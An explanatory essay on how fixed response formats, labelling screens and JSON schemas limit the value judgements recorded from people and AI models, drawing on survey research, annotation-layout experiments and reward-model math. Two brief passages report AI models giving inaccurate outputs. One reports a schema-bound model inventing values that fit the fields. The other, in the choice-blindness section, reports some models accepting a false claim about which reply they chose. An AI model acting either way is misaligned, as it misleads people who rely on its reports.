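# How Response Formats and Schemas Limit the Values AI Systems Can Express

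## Response formats and the points where they limit value judgements

Developers train and test AI systems on very large numbers of judgements, many of them about values, such as which of two replies is more honest, how harmful a request is, or whether an action would be wrong. People usually give these judgements by clicking one of two buttons, moving a slider or picking a label from a list, rather than by writing out what they think. AI systems answer in similar ways when researchers test them or when other software requests a decision from them. The form an answer must take is its *response format*. A fixed format makes answers easy to collect and count, and it determines in advance which answers are possible.

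Pollsters faced this problem long before AI developers did. Pew Research Center distinguishes open-ended questions, which people answer in their own words, from closed-ended ones, where they choose from a list. After the 2008 US presidential election, pollsters asked voters in both forms which one issue had mattered most to their vote. The closed-ended form listed five issues, including the economy, but also let people name an issue that wasn't listed. The economy was the choice of 58% of those given the list and 35% of those answering without one.

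In software, the counterpart of the answer sheet is a *schema*, a machine-readable description of the fields an output must contain and the values each field may take. Many developers write schemas in JSON Schema, which is based on JSON, a plain-text format for data arranged in named fields. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft for the body that writes internet standards, defines a schema by its "valid set", the set of documents that satisfy it. Every document is either in that set or outside it. A schema can be the single word "true", which admits every document, or "false", which admits none.

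Response formats share a mathematical structure in which every judgement must be one of a fixed set of answers. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a rating as a function that assigns the thing judged a number from a fixed set, 1 to 10 in the experiments, and a comparison as one of three symbols meaning better, worse or equal. Someone who finds two replies good in ways that can't be compared cannot express that judgement with any of the three symbols.

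### Where formats act

Much of the work of labelling training data is done for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect people's judgements of its outputs and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a single score. The usual formula converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one response to the other. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its outputs earn higher scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, but within that part, information missing from the recorded judgements cannot affect the scores.

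Labelling screens offer different choices. In Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, labellers chatted with a model and rated each pair of replies on an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow a tie. Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, has a tie button. Other sites show a thumbs up and a thumbs down beside a single reply. Developers often discard the finer detail. Lambert notes that the eight-point answers were reduced to "better" or "worse" before a reward model was trained on them. Lambert also says that the effects of small screen changes on how people interact with a model are not well studied.

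Researchers who test a model's values give similar forms to the model itself. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) presents a model with two descriptions of the state of the world and requires it to reply with only "A" or "B", whichever it would prefer. Another version of the prompt lets the model reason before it answers, but the researchers still extract one letter. Here, a value that an AI system *expresses* is a pattern in outputs like these, such as picking the honest option over the kind one in nine cases out of ten. The pattern doesn't show whether the system holds that value in any deeper sense.

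Developers set a response format for a deployed model when a program will read its answers. A company might have a model sort complaints and require a field called "verdict" whose only values are "acceptable" and "unacceptable". OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* and Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, both guides for developers, explain how to attach a JSON schema to a request that the model's output must fit. With Anthropic's service, Claude can return only the keys that the developer listed. The model can still refuse on safety grounds, because OpenAI puts refusals in a separate field and Anthropic lets them override the schema. But it can answer "it depends" only if the developer has provided a way to do so.

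### One judgement in four formats

In an invented case, a man learns that a friend's late husband once had an affair, and wonders whether to tell her. Someone considers the case and concludes that telling her would be wrong unless she asked, and that either choice leaves something to regret. That judgement contains a verdict, an exception, and an acknowledgement of regret either way. For each of four formats, the table shows one plausible answer expressing this judgement, alongside a quite different judgement that would produce the same record.

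| Format | Question | Recorded answer | A different judgement with the same record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Would it be wrong to tell her? | Yes | It would be wrong even if she asked. |
| Score from 1 to 7 | How acceptable would it be to tell her? | 3 | It is mildly wrong in every case, and silence costs nothing. |
| Choice between two responses | Which reply is better: "Tell her, she deserves the truth" or "Say nothing, it would only hurt her"? | The second | Both replies are poor, but the second has a gentler tone. |
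| Label from a list of five | Is telling her required, admirable, permitted, wrong, or not a moral matter? | Wrong | The dead have a right to privacy. |

None of these formats can record the respondent's condition that the widow should be told only if she asks. A score offers more options than yes or no, but they express degree, and this judgement depends on whether she has asked. The respondent might give telling her a 2 if she has not asked and a 6 if she has, then settle on a number in between, such as 3, according to how likely she seems to ask. That score partly reflects a guess about the widow. In the pair of replies, neither recommends waiting for her question, so the labeller rewards the nearer one. A model that learns from many such choices may come to recommend silence even to people whose friend has already asked. Adding a sixth label, "depends on the circumstances", would show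 that the judgement is conditional without identifying the condition.

### Exclusion, displacement and construction

Formats do this damage in different ways, which need different remedies. *Exclusion* means that the format has no place for a judgement or part of one. In the example, all four rows exclude the regret. A labeller who objects to the omission may be able to skip the item, but then the whole judgement is lost. Exclusion is hard to detect from the dataset alone, because a missing judgement could be one that nobody made or one that nobody could record. To find out, researchers have to ask the question again in a format that allows fuller answers and compare the results.

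*Displacement* means that an answer with no slot of its own goes into the nearest one, as when the conditional verdict becomes a flat "wrong". The dataset then holds a misleading answer. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gives a sense of the size of the effect in tests of models. It added a compromise and a reframed alternative to moral dilemmas with two options, then compared which values the chosen options stood for. With four options instead of two, the share of choices classed under wisdom rose by 8.4 percentage points for both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and by 6.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share classed under freedom fell by 7.1, 7.5 and 4.7 points respectively. No other class changed by as much as four points.

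A profile of these models based on the two-option version would have shown somewhat more attachment to freedom and clearly less to wisdom. Displacement probably doesn't fully explain the difference. A compromise tends to count as wise, and models will choose wise options more often when more of them are available, whatever their prior leanings.

*Construction* differs from the other cases because the respondent had no judgement to lose and produces an answer only because the question requires one. Survey researchers call such an answer a *non-attitude*. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for non-attitudes in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI replies. In one exchange, the user writes "Hello" and the model greets them and offers help. One person rated this exchange on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100. It is hard to see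 what view about greetings could explain all three ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues collected 44 cases in which a person rated an identical exchange twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes and classed another 14 as constructed preferences, meaning that the person had real considerations in mind but assembled them differently each time. One person gave the same bland answer about whether Kanye is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Both groups count as construction in the sense above, since the person had no settled judgement before the question. These proportions describe only ratings that had already proved inconsistent, and they rest on the researchers' own reading of each case, so they do not show that most labels are empty. Ghafouri and colleagues expect labels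 to be sound when people share an understanding of what they are rating, hold stable views about it, and use an interface that does not distort those views. They think many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse reply meet that standard.

OpenAI warns developers that a model given a schema will always try to fit it, and may make things up when the input has nothing to do with the fields. A complaint sorter given a recipe may still return "acceptable". OpenAI advises developers to say in the prompt what the model should return in such cases, for instance empty values.

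A forced choice, meaning a question with no way to decline or be neutral, can displace a model's view or construct a preference where the model has none, and the recorded answer can be exactly the same in both cases. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports on 24 language models that could choose a side or answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". When the researchers asked the models directly for their preferences, between 48.2% and 100% of answers were one of these two neutral options, depending on the model. A forced choice would have required an A or a B instead. Some of those letters would have replaced a conditional view, and others would have been given where there was no view at all. *Mind the Gap* allows for both possibilities. It treats "Depends" as a valid stance on a complex moral question, but warns that forced comparisons can impose decisive preferences where a model may have none.

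Repeating the question helps somewhat to tell real views from invented answers. A person with the view in the example would answer "yes, wrong" each time, whereas an invented answer should vary. But a respondent with no view who always picks the first option is also consistent, so researchers need to change the order of the options and the wording of the question too.

### How much one answer can carry

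There is a hard ceiling on what any fixed format can convey, and it comes from the theory of communication. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured the information in a choice from a finite set of messages by the logarithm of their number. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, the amount in a choice between two equally likely alternatives. Let *J* be a person's judgement, *A* the recorded answer and *K* the number of options. Then

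$$I(J;A) \le H(A) \le \log_2 K.$$

The left-hand term, *I(J;A)*, is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the answer reduces uncertainty about the judgement. *H(A)* is the entropy of the answer, or how uncertain it is before we see it. The first inequality holds because *I(J;A)* equals *H(A)* minus the uncertainty about the answer that remains once we know the judgement, which cannot be negative. The second holds because entropy is greatest when all *K* answers are equally likely, in which case it equals log₂ *K*. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves a version of this bound for choosing the best of several training runs, where picking one of eight conveys at most three bits.

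An answer chosen from two options carries at most 1 bit of information. The maximum is 2.32 bits for five labels, 2.81 for a seven-point score and 6.64 for a 100-point slider. Answers usually carry less than the maximum because they are seldom equally likely. If nine people in ten answer yes, a yes-or-no question yields about 0.47 bits on average. Reducing an eight-point comparison to better-or-worse lowers the maximum from 3 bits to 1.

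Richer response formats can save time overall, even when each answer takes longer. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a program to tell positive words from negative ones, using simulated annotators built from human data. The program needed 1,310 answers to reach 75% accuracy when the annotator gave two-way labels. It needed 468 when the annotator picked the most positive or most negative of four words and labelled it, and 191 when the annotator ranked all four and marked where the positive ones stopped. People take 4.4 seconds to give a label, 6.5 to make a pick and about 17 to rank. At those speeds, the labels would take around 95 minutes in all, the picks 51 and the rankings 55.

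More capacity does not make an answer more valid, meaning more faithful to what the person thinks. For one thing, people may not be able to use the extra capacity. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviews experiments in which people judged simple qualities such as the pitch of a tone or the saltiness of a solution. On average, their answers carried 2.6 bits of information, enough to distinguish about six or seven categories. In one experiment, people judged the position of a pointer on a line. When they could answer with any number from 0 to 100, their answers carried 3.25 bits, about half the maximum and no more than when they could choose only from the positions actually in use. These were sensory judgements with right answers, so the figures do not transfer directly to moral judgements, but they give reason to doubt that a slider records a hundred distinct degrees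 of disapproval.

People did somewhat better when the thing they judged varied in more than one way. Their judgements of a dot's position in a square, which varies both horizontally and vertically, conveyed 4.6 bits. If moral judgement is anything like this, adding a separate field for the condition would improve the example more than using a finer scale of wrongness.

Capacity also doesn't depend on what the bits are about. Shannon called the meaning of messages "irrelevant to the engineering problem", which was reasonable for telephone lines. The person who rated a greeting 10, 50 and 100 used nearly the whole slider but revealed nothing about their values. But a one-bit choice between two replies can be entirely sound when one is plainly better.

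The ceiling applies to each answer separately, so several short answers can together express a judgement that one could not. For example, a respondent might be asked whether it would be wrong to tell the widow if she has not asked, and then whether it would be wrong if she has. Answering yes and then no takes two bits and shows that the judgement depends on whether she asked. A third question could recover the regret. But whoever writes the questions has to think of the condition and the regret in advance.

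## Answer options and question layout in surveys and annotation tasks

University of Michigan interviewers asked a group of Americans several policy questions in 1956 and repeated them to the same people in 1958 and 1960. Philip Converse analysed the answers in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) and found them very unstable. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

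Unstable answers alone don't prove that people had no opinion, because people do change their minds. The timing was better evidence. If people had been changing their minds gradually, their answers should have matched less well over four years than over two, but they matched about equally well. A mixture of two groups would produce this pattern, one with fixed views and one answering more or less at random, since random answers don't become more random with time. This two-group model fitted one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, almost perfectly, but fitted the others less well.

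Christopher Achen disputed Converse's conclusion in 1975. A vague question can lead someone with a steady view to answer differently from one interview to the next, and when Achen corrected for this kind of error, people's underlying views looked far more stable. For form design, Converse's conclusion implies that many people need a way to say they have no opinion, while Achen's implies that they mostly need a clearer question.

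Ghafouri and colleagues apply Converse's argument to RLHF, but they note that comparing two replies is often a more direct task than giving an opinion on housing policy. They therefore expect non-attitudes mainly where labellers have to judge political neutrality, emotional support or whether a reply is appropriate.

### "No opinion" and middle options

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested what happens when people can opt out of a question. Their book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) collects experiments in which random parts of a sample heard different versions of a question. In one experiment, 6.8% of people said they didn't know when asked whether local courts dealt too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals. When the question added "or don't you have enough information about the courts to say?", 29.0% chose that option, according to Effortmark's *Book review*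 (2011). Adding the option therefore increased the share of people who gave no opinion by more than 20 percentage points.

Schuman and Presser also asked about bills that almost nobody could have heard of. When the question didn't mention "don't know", around 30% of people gave an opinion anyway. According to the book, as quoted by Effortmark, they made an "educated (though often wrong) guess" about the bill and then gave a reasonable answer about the bill they had imagined. For example, if someone supports a monetary bill because they suppose it is meant to curb inflation, their answer only reveals their view on inflation.

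A middle option, such as keeping a penalty "about the same as now", is a position on the issue, unlike "no opinion". Schuman and Presser found that the share of people choosing the middle was typically 10 to 20 percentage points higher when it was offered than when they had to volunteer it, but the ratio between the two opposing sides usually changed little. A pollster who only wants to know which side is ahead can therefore leave out the middle fairly safely, but doing so would distort an estimate of how many people want any change. Some people pick the middle to avoid admitting ignorance, especially if they feel they ought to have a view. A form with a middle option and no "don't know" therefore mixes moderates with people who have no opinion.

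In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) argued against always offering "don't know", based on nine experiments in three household surveys. They worried that it encourages *satisficing*, or settling for an acceptable answer instead of doing the work needed to find one's own. People with less education were the most drawn to the option, but it also attracted people who were putting in little effort or had reached the later questions. Offering it did not make the remaining answers more consistent over time, as it should have if it had removed only empty answers. This suggests that it also removed real opinions that people would have reported with a little more effort.

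Those interviews took place around 1990, face to face or by telephone. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024) repeated the comparison online with 4,810 Americans. Everyone said whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and a random half could also answer "don't know". Both groups could skip questions. The group without "don't know" skipped 10 times out of 19,240, while the other group answered "don't know" or skipped 2,868 times, a rate of 15%. The rate reached 38.5% for the estate tax. One participant, who had to answer the estate tax question a second time without the option, wrote to the researchers that the answer was "forced and therefore invalid". People don't seem to treat a skip button as a way to say they have no view, which is a problem for any labelling screen that relies on one.

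When "don't know" was available, average support for the policies among all respondents fell from 67.3% to 58.8%, and on three questions a majority disappeared. Among people who took a side, the balance moved by only about one point on average, a change too small to distinguish from chance, which fits the view of Krosnick and colleagues. The change was larger among the least informed, who had answered at most one of five factual questions about politics correctly. This group divided almost evenly on the estate tax without the option, but when it was offered, only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep the tax. Guesses had apparently pulled the group's recorded opinion towards an even split. The group's figures also moved by 5 to 7 points on abortion and infrastructure, though on three of the eight issues Elkjær and Wlezien found no shift of the kind they had predicted.

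A "don't know" option mostly loses answers on familiar issues, but it keeps guesses out of the data on obscure ones. Labelling tasks contain both kinds of question, often in the same batch.

### Open and closed questions

In their best-known comparison, Schuman and Presser asked people what was most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. Of the people who chose from a list of five answers, 61.5% picked "to think for themselves", but only 4.6% of those who answered in their own words gave an answer that fitted that category.

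The list may have put the value into people's heads, or they may already have held it. Someone who cares a great deal about independent thought may not mention it unprompted, because it seems too obvious or because the question brings school subjects to mind first. The open question measures what occurs to people, while the closed one measures what they choose from alternatives someone else has supplied. This difference particularly affects answers about values, because most people hold more values than they can list in the few seconds an interviewer allows.

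An "other" box does less than one might hope to keep listed options from displacing other answers. In a 1987 article in *Science*, Schuman and Jacqueline Scott described an experiment that asked people what the country's most important problem was. They listed four issues that people rarely raised, including the quality of public schools and pollution, and told respondents that they could name a different problem if they preferred. About 60% chose one of the four, compared with 2.4% of people who answered without a list.

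Open questions also have defects. Pew Research Center notes that people leave them unanswered more often than closed ones, both online and by telephone. Someone also has to sort the replies into categories afterwards, so answers are still partly forced into categories, but later and out of the respondent's sight. The wording of an open question can also narrow the answers in ways its author didn't intend, and Schuman and Presser thought researchers could discover this only by running both open and closed versions. Still, Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, tested experimentally whether open-ended comments reflect people's important concerns and found that, on balance, they do.

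### The Moral Machine dispute

The largest collection of forced moral choices came from a website called the Moral Machine. Visitors had to choose between two outcomes for a self-driving car with failed brakes, and somebody died in both. Edmond Awad and colleagues, in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), analysed about 40 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied the victims' age, sex, fitness, social status and number, among other things, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature raised someone's chance of being spared. The strongest preferences were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. A preference for people of higher status was among the weaker ones.

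Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray suspected that the format had produced much of this apparent preference for unequal treatment, because visitors who thought the car should ignore age had no way to say so. In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), they revised the question so that people could ask for equal treatment. Participants overwhelmingly wanted cars to ignore gender, age and status.

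The Moral Machine team defended its work in a reply in the same journal, and there is a reasonable case for the forced choice. People who give no weight to age will spare the older person in some scenarios and the younger in others, depending on the other details. Those choices cancel out across many scenarios, so a consistent preference for sparing the young means that age influenced people's choices. People may also choose an explicit "treat them equally" option because it sounds good, without having faced the trade-off.

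But a lean towards one option doesn't show how strongly people feel. If nearly everyone thought age should hardly count, but let it break the tie in favour of a child when pressed, the forced format would record a large preference even though each person's preference was very small. The two studies may also have measured different judgements. A person can think that one death would be slightly less terrible than another and still object to a manufacturer programming that preference into a car. The second judgement is surely more relevant to deciding how cars should behave, and respondents couldn't express it by choosing between the Moral Machine's two pictures.

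### Question order, screen layout and hate-speech labels

Even when the answer options stay the same, what surrounds them can change people's answers. In 1940 the pollster Elmo Roper found that 54% of Americans thought the country should "forbid" public speeches against democracy. When he asked a comparable group whether it should "allow" them, only 25% said yes, rather than the roughly 46% the first result would suggest. Effortmark reports that Schuman and Presser found the same gap in the 1970s, apparently because forbidding sounds harsher than not allowing. They also found pairs of wordings that made no difference, such as "abortion" and "ending a pregnancy", so it is hard to tell in advance which words will matter.

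The order of questions can matter even more. In 1948, 37% of Americans said the United States should admit Communist reporters when they were asked that question first, but 73% said so when they were first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters. Most people had said yes to the question about Russia, which led them to consider fairness when they answered the next one, and fairness seemed to require another yes. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and got 55% and 75%.

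The layout of labelling screens has similar effects. In *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (2022), Jacob Beck and colleagues had people judge whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. With both questions on one screen, people marked 41.3% of tweets as hate speech and 40.0% as offensive. With the questions on separate screens, the figures were 46.6% and 35.4% when hate speech came first, and 39.3% and 33.8% when offensive language came first. The share marked as hate speech differed by 7.3 points between the two orders.

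Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) then tested whether such differences carry through to models trained on the labels in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They recruited 917 American annotators to label 3,000 English-language tweets and randomly assigned each annotator to one of five layouts. All annotators read the same definitions and examples, then judged up to 50 tweets each. Three people judged every tweet in every layout, for about 9,000 judgements per layout.

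| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for the whole batch, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for the whole batch, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

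The layout with the most hate-speech labels produced a quarter more of them than the layout with the fewest. Showing both labels on a single screen produced the fewest of each, and Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is also the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. They suggest that annotators may have ticked one box and moved on when both applied, or that seeing the labels together may have made them think too hard about the difference. The order may also have mattered, since the hate-speech button came first in the list, and the researchers regret not testing the reverse order.

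In both experiments, people applied the hate-speech label more often when they met that question first. Displacement could explain this. An annotator who finds a tweet nasty but sees only a hate-speech question may use it to register disapproval, even knowing that a milder label is coming. The hate-speech rate was also highest in the layout that asked about hate speech for the whole batch before mentioning offensive language again. But neither study tested this explanation, and fatigue could also account for the result, since people working through the same 50 tweets a second time may flag less.

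Kern and colleagues trained separate classifiers on each layout's labels, mainly using BERT, a 2018 language model that was then standard for such work but is now dated. They trained on 2,250 of the tweets and tested on the other 750, measuring balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on tweets with and without the label. When tested on labels from all five layouts together, the offensive-language classifiers scored from 77.2% for the single screen to 80.2% for two screens with offensive language first. The hate-speech classifiers scored from 68.1% to 70.4%. Models trained on the layout that asked about hate speech only after a whole batch of offensive-language questions also needed more data to reach acceptable performance.

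These differences are small. More surprisingly, the classifiers predicted labels from the layout they were trained on no better than labels from the others. Some layouts' labels were harder for every model to predict, regardless of its training labels. If each layout had led annotators to a different concept of hate speech, a model should have been best at predicting labels from its own layout. It seems more likely that the layouts changed how readily or carefully people applied a label than that they produced five different concepts.

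The single screen was a partial exception. Kern and colleagues compared the classifiers' predictions using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. On offensive language, the four classifiers trained on separate-screen labels agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90, but the single-screen classifier agreed with them at only 0.68 to 0.75. Human labels for hate speech agreed even less between layouts, at 0.48 to 0.60. Different people worked in each layout, so some of that disagreement would have appeared even if the layout had been the same. We can't tell how much, because no second group used the same layout.

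No layout came out as the best. Kern and colleagues recommend mixing several within one project, so that the quirks of a single layout don't affect all the data, and documenting the layouts used. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, add that the order of the items matters as well as the order of the questions. A borderline tweet can look worse after a bad one, or milder by contrast. They advise shuffling the items separately for each annotator. They also warn that people tend to accept an AI system's suggested label when a screen displays it and asks them to confirm it.

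### Changing how people answer

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately used the influence of the form, which has so far been treated here as a fault. An algorithm that learns from people's choices has to assume something about how they choose. The team tried to get people to choose the way the algorithm assumes, whereas researchers usually try to adjust the assumption to fit people.

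Their participants learned a simple game in which a delivery vehicle moves around a grid. In one version each move costs a point, a coin earns one and reaching the destination earns 50. Participants then saw pairs of short paths and chose between them. One common assumption is that people prefer the path with the higher *partial return*, the sum of the points earned along it. Another is that they prefer the path with the lower *regret*:

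$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right].$$

Here *V\*(s)* is the best total still obtainable from position *s*, and *Q\*(s, a)* is the best total still obtainable after making move *a* from that position, so each term is the number of points lost by a move. A vehicle that collects coins while wandering off course can have a higher partial return than one heading straight for the destination, but also higher regret. The paper explains the difference with a lottery, where winning is better than losing if judged by partial return, but buying the ticket was a mistake if judged by regret.

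The first intervention displayed the hidden quantity, either partial return or regret, beside each path. Nobody told participants to use it, but their choices moved clearly towards whichever quantity they saw. For most dataset sizes, the reward functions learned from these choices also led to near-optimal play more often. This was only a proof of concept, because real developers don't know the true scores, which is why they ask people in the first place.

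In the second experiment, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the quantities, with ten people in each group. Choices again moved strongly towards the target. The regret training improved what the algorithm learned, while the partial-return training made it worse, which the researchers attributed to limits on what an algorithm can recover from partial-return choices. They then taught new groups in the delivery game and tested them in a different game, involving a spaceship. People trained in partial return kept using it in the new game, but people trained in regret didn't, and they reported more difficulty concentrating and following the method.

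The third intervention changed only the question, which any labelling team could easily do. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them towards regret, but not significantly. Each of these groups had nine people. In a version of the game with random teleporting, a third wording moved people significantly towards a different model from the one intended. The wording of a question can therefore shift preferences, but not yet reliably in the intended direction.

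Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they are trying to change how people turn their values into choices, not the values themselves. That is a fair description of the delivery game, because the researchers had taught everyone the scoring rules. The values to recover were therefore known, and a person who learns to add up the points measures them better. If one labeller judges paths by their results and another by the quality of the driving, an algorithm that assumes they use the same criterion will be wrong about at least one of them.

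This is harder to say about moral judgements, which have no answer key to check against. Suppose labellers comparing two pieces of medical advice learn to consider only immediate outcomes. Their answers will become more consistent and easier to learn from, but concerns about honesty or consent will drop out of the data. Agreement could rise because the training removed confusion or because it removed a consideration, and the answers alone won't show which. The experiment also discarded every "can't tell" answer, so we can learn little from it about people whom neither rule helped to decide. The paper sensibly suggests collecting separate datasets under different assumptions and combining them, since each captures something the other misses.

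Whether this kind of training is legitimate depends on the labellers' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three: extension, evidence and authority. Labellers who act as an extension of the developers apply the developers' standards, so teaching them a rule is ordinary job training. If their answers are evidence about some question, training is welcome as long as it removes mistakes. But if labellers have authority, because the system ought to follow the views of people like them, teaching them which answers to prefer defeats the purpose of asking. According to the paper, developers often explain such design choices only partly or not at all in their technical reports.

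### Labellers who don't notice a swapped choice

All of these experiments assume that a labeller who clicked on a reply preferred it at that moment. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold to such choices. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI replies. After some choices, participants saw the selected reply on a new page and were asked to justify choosing it. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected reply instead, under a heading that called it the participant's choice. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a switch *choice blindness*.

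In 91% of the 200 swaps, people justified the reply they were shown without objecting that they had chosen a different one. Thirty-nine of the 50 people missed all four swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer came to be associated with Venus, the morning star. The page then displayed a reply calling Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

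This does not mean that 91% of preference labels are worthless, because nobody swaps the answers in ordinary labelling and the first click may have been sensible. Staying silent also does not always mean that a person noticed nothing. Some of the justifications described the reply the person had originally chosen, and nine people who never objected during the task described the trick afterwards. Paid online workers have reasons not to dispute what a page shows them. Many of the pairs were probably also close calls, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

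Wu also cites earlier work on moral and political attitudes, in which people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps as they happened. People seem to retain their own principles better than an opinion about two unfamiliar paragraphs. This is mildly encouraging for direct questions about values, but most RLHF labels come from comparing unfamiliar paragraphs, and developers infer values from those labels.

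The same study ran a version of the experiment on fifteen language models, most of them now at least a generation old. Each model chose a reply, and the experimenter then thanked it for choosing the other one. Nine of the fifteen accepted this false attribution in at most 1.5% of cases. Four models accepted it significantly more often when their first answer had been only a label, with no reasons left in the conversation to check against. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models almost never accepted it in either format, presumably because they went back to the replies themselves.

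### RLHF as a survey

Labels may respond to wording, order and layout in the way that survey answers do. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that collecting labels is, at least in part, survey research. RLHF draws judgements from a group of people, filters them and combines them into a result, just as a poll does. They find that current practice falls short of polling standards. Developers often don't define the population whose views they want. They also fall short on *construct validity*, the extent to which a question measures what its author says it measures.

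Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could answer consistently, so repeating the question wouldn't expose the problem. The data would appear to show disagreement about which reply was better, when the labellers had been answering different questions. A pollster would try to catch this by testing the question on a few people beforehand and asking what they thought it meant.

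Detailed instructions would make the three labellers agree more, but a pollster who told people in advance what a good answer looked like would be running a bad poll. D'Alonzo and colleagues therefore describe RLHF as a hybrid of survey research and content moderation, the work of deciding what a platform permits. Moderators are supposed to follow company policy, so firm instructions are appropriate for them. D'Alonzo and colleagues object to presenting the result as human preferences when the company has already decided much of what counts as good behaviour and has filtered out or collapsed the disagreements.

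Eckman and colleagues rely on OpenAI's public reports and product documents since 2017, so they can't determine how carefully the company tests its labelling screens in private. The evidence does support their complaint about disclosure, because outsiders can't tell whether a label reflects the labeller's own values or the instructions. Published polls normally include the exact question and answer options, and Eckman and colleagues ask AI developers to do the equivalent by releasing their labelling instructions and screenshots.

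## Pairwise choices and the reward models trained on them

Most RLHF labels are choices between two replies, and developers have good reasons for preferring this format. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can describe it. It therefore makes sense to show them finished replies instead of asking for rules. Comparing takes one click and needs no shared scale. One labeller might score two replies 6 and 4 out of 10 and another might score them 9 and 8, but both can pick the first reply without agreeing on what a 6 means. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that comparisons fit easily into established statistical models of choice.

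Reward models turn people's pairwise choices into scores, and the later training of the language model uses only those scores. If two quite different states of opinion lead to the same scores, the difference is lost, however carefully people answered.

### From a click to a score

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives every reply a score and sets the probability that someone prefers reply *A* to reply *B* at

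$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

Here *r* with a subscript is a reply's score, *e* is a constant, about 2.718, and the symbol ≻ means "is preferred to". The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by *e* to the power of *A*'s score gives the second. Equal scores mean a 50% chance of choosing *A*, a lead of 1 for *A* means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%.

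To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small final layer that outputs a single number. They then train it on labelled pairs. As Lambert sets out, the loss for each pair, which training tries to make small, is

$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big).$$

The prompt is *x*, the chosen reply is *y* with subscript *c*, and the rejected reply is *y* with subscript *r*. The reward model's parameters are θ, and *r* with subscript θ is the score it gives a reply to that prompt. The logarithm is natural. If the chosen reply scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13 and training changes little. The loss rises to 2.13 if the chosen reply scores 2 points lower, and training then strongly pushes the scores in the other direction. Minimising the average loss makes the recorded choices as probable as the model can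 make them.

Only the gap between scores affects the loss, so adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged. A reward model trained this way can learn which of two replies people prefer without learning whether either is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, points out that using the formula does not commit anyone to the claim that human values are a single number. However, the single score still determines which replies the language model learns to produce.

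### How strength and headcount merge

Suppose 100 people compare *A* and *B*, and 60 choose *A*. For a score gap *d*, the average loss is

$$-0.6 \log \sigma(d) - 0.4 \log \sigma(-d).$$

Its slope is σ(*d*) − 0.6, so the loss is smallest where σ(*d*) equals 0.6. That happens at *d* = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Sixty of the 100 people may firmly prefer *A* while the other 40 firmly prefer *B*. Or all 100 may be nearly indifferent, each with a 60% chance of choosing *A*. The fitted reward gap is 0.41 either way. The two cases call for different decisions from a developer, because a system that always produces *A* would badly disappoint 40 people in the divided group and hardly anyone in the indifferent one. For the divided group, it might be better to let users choose.

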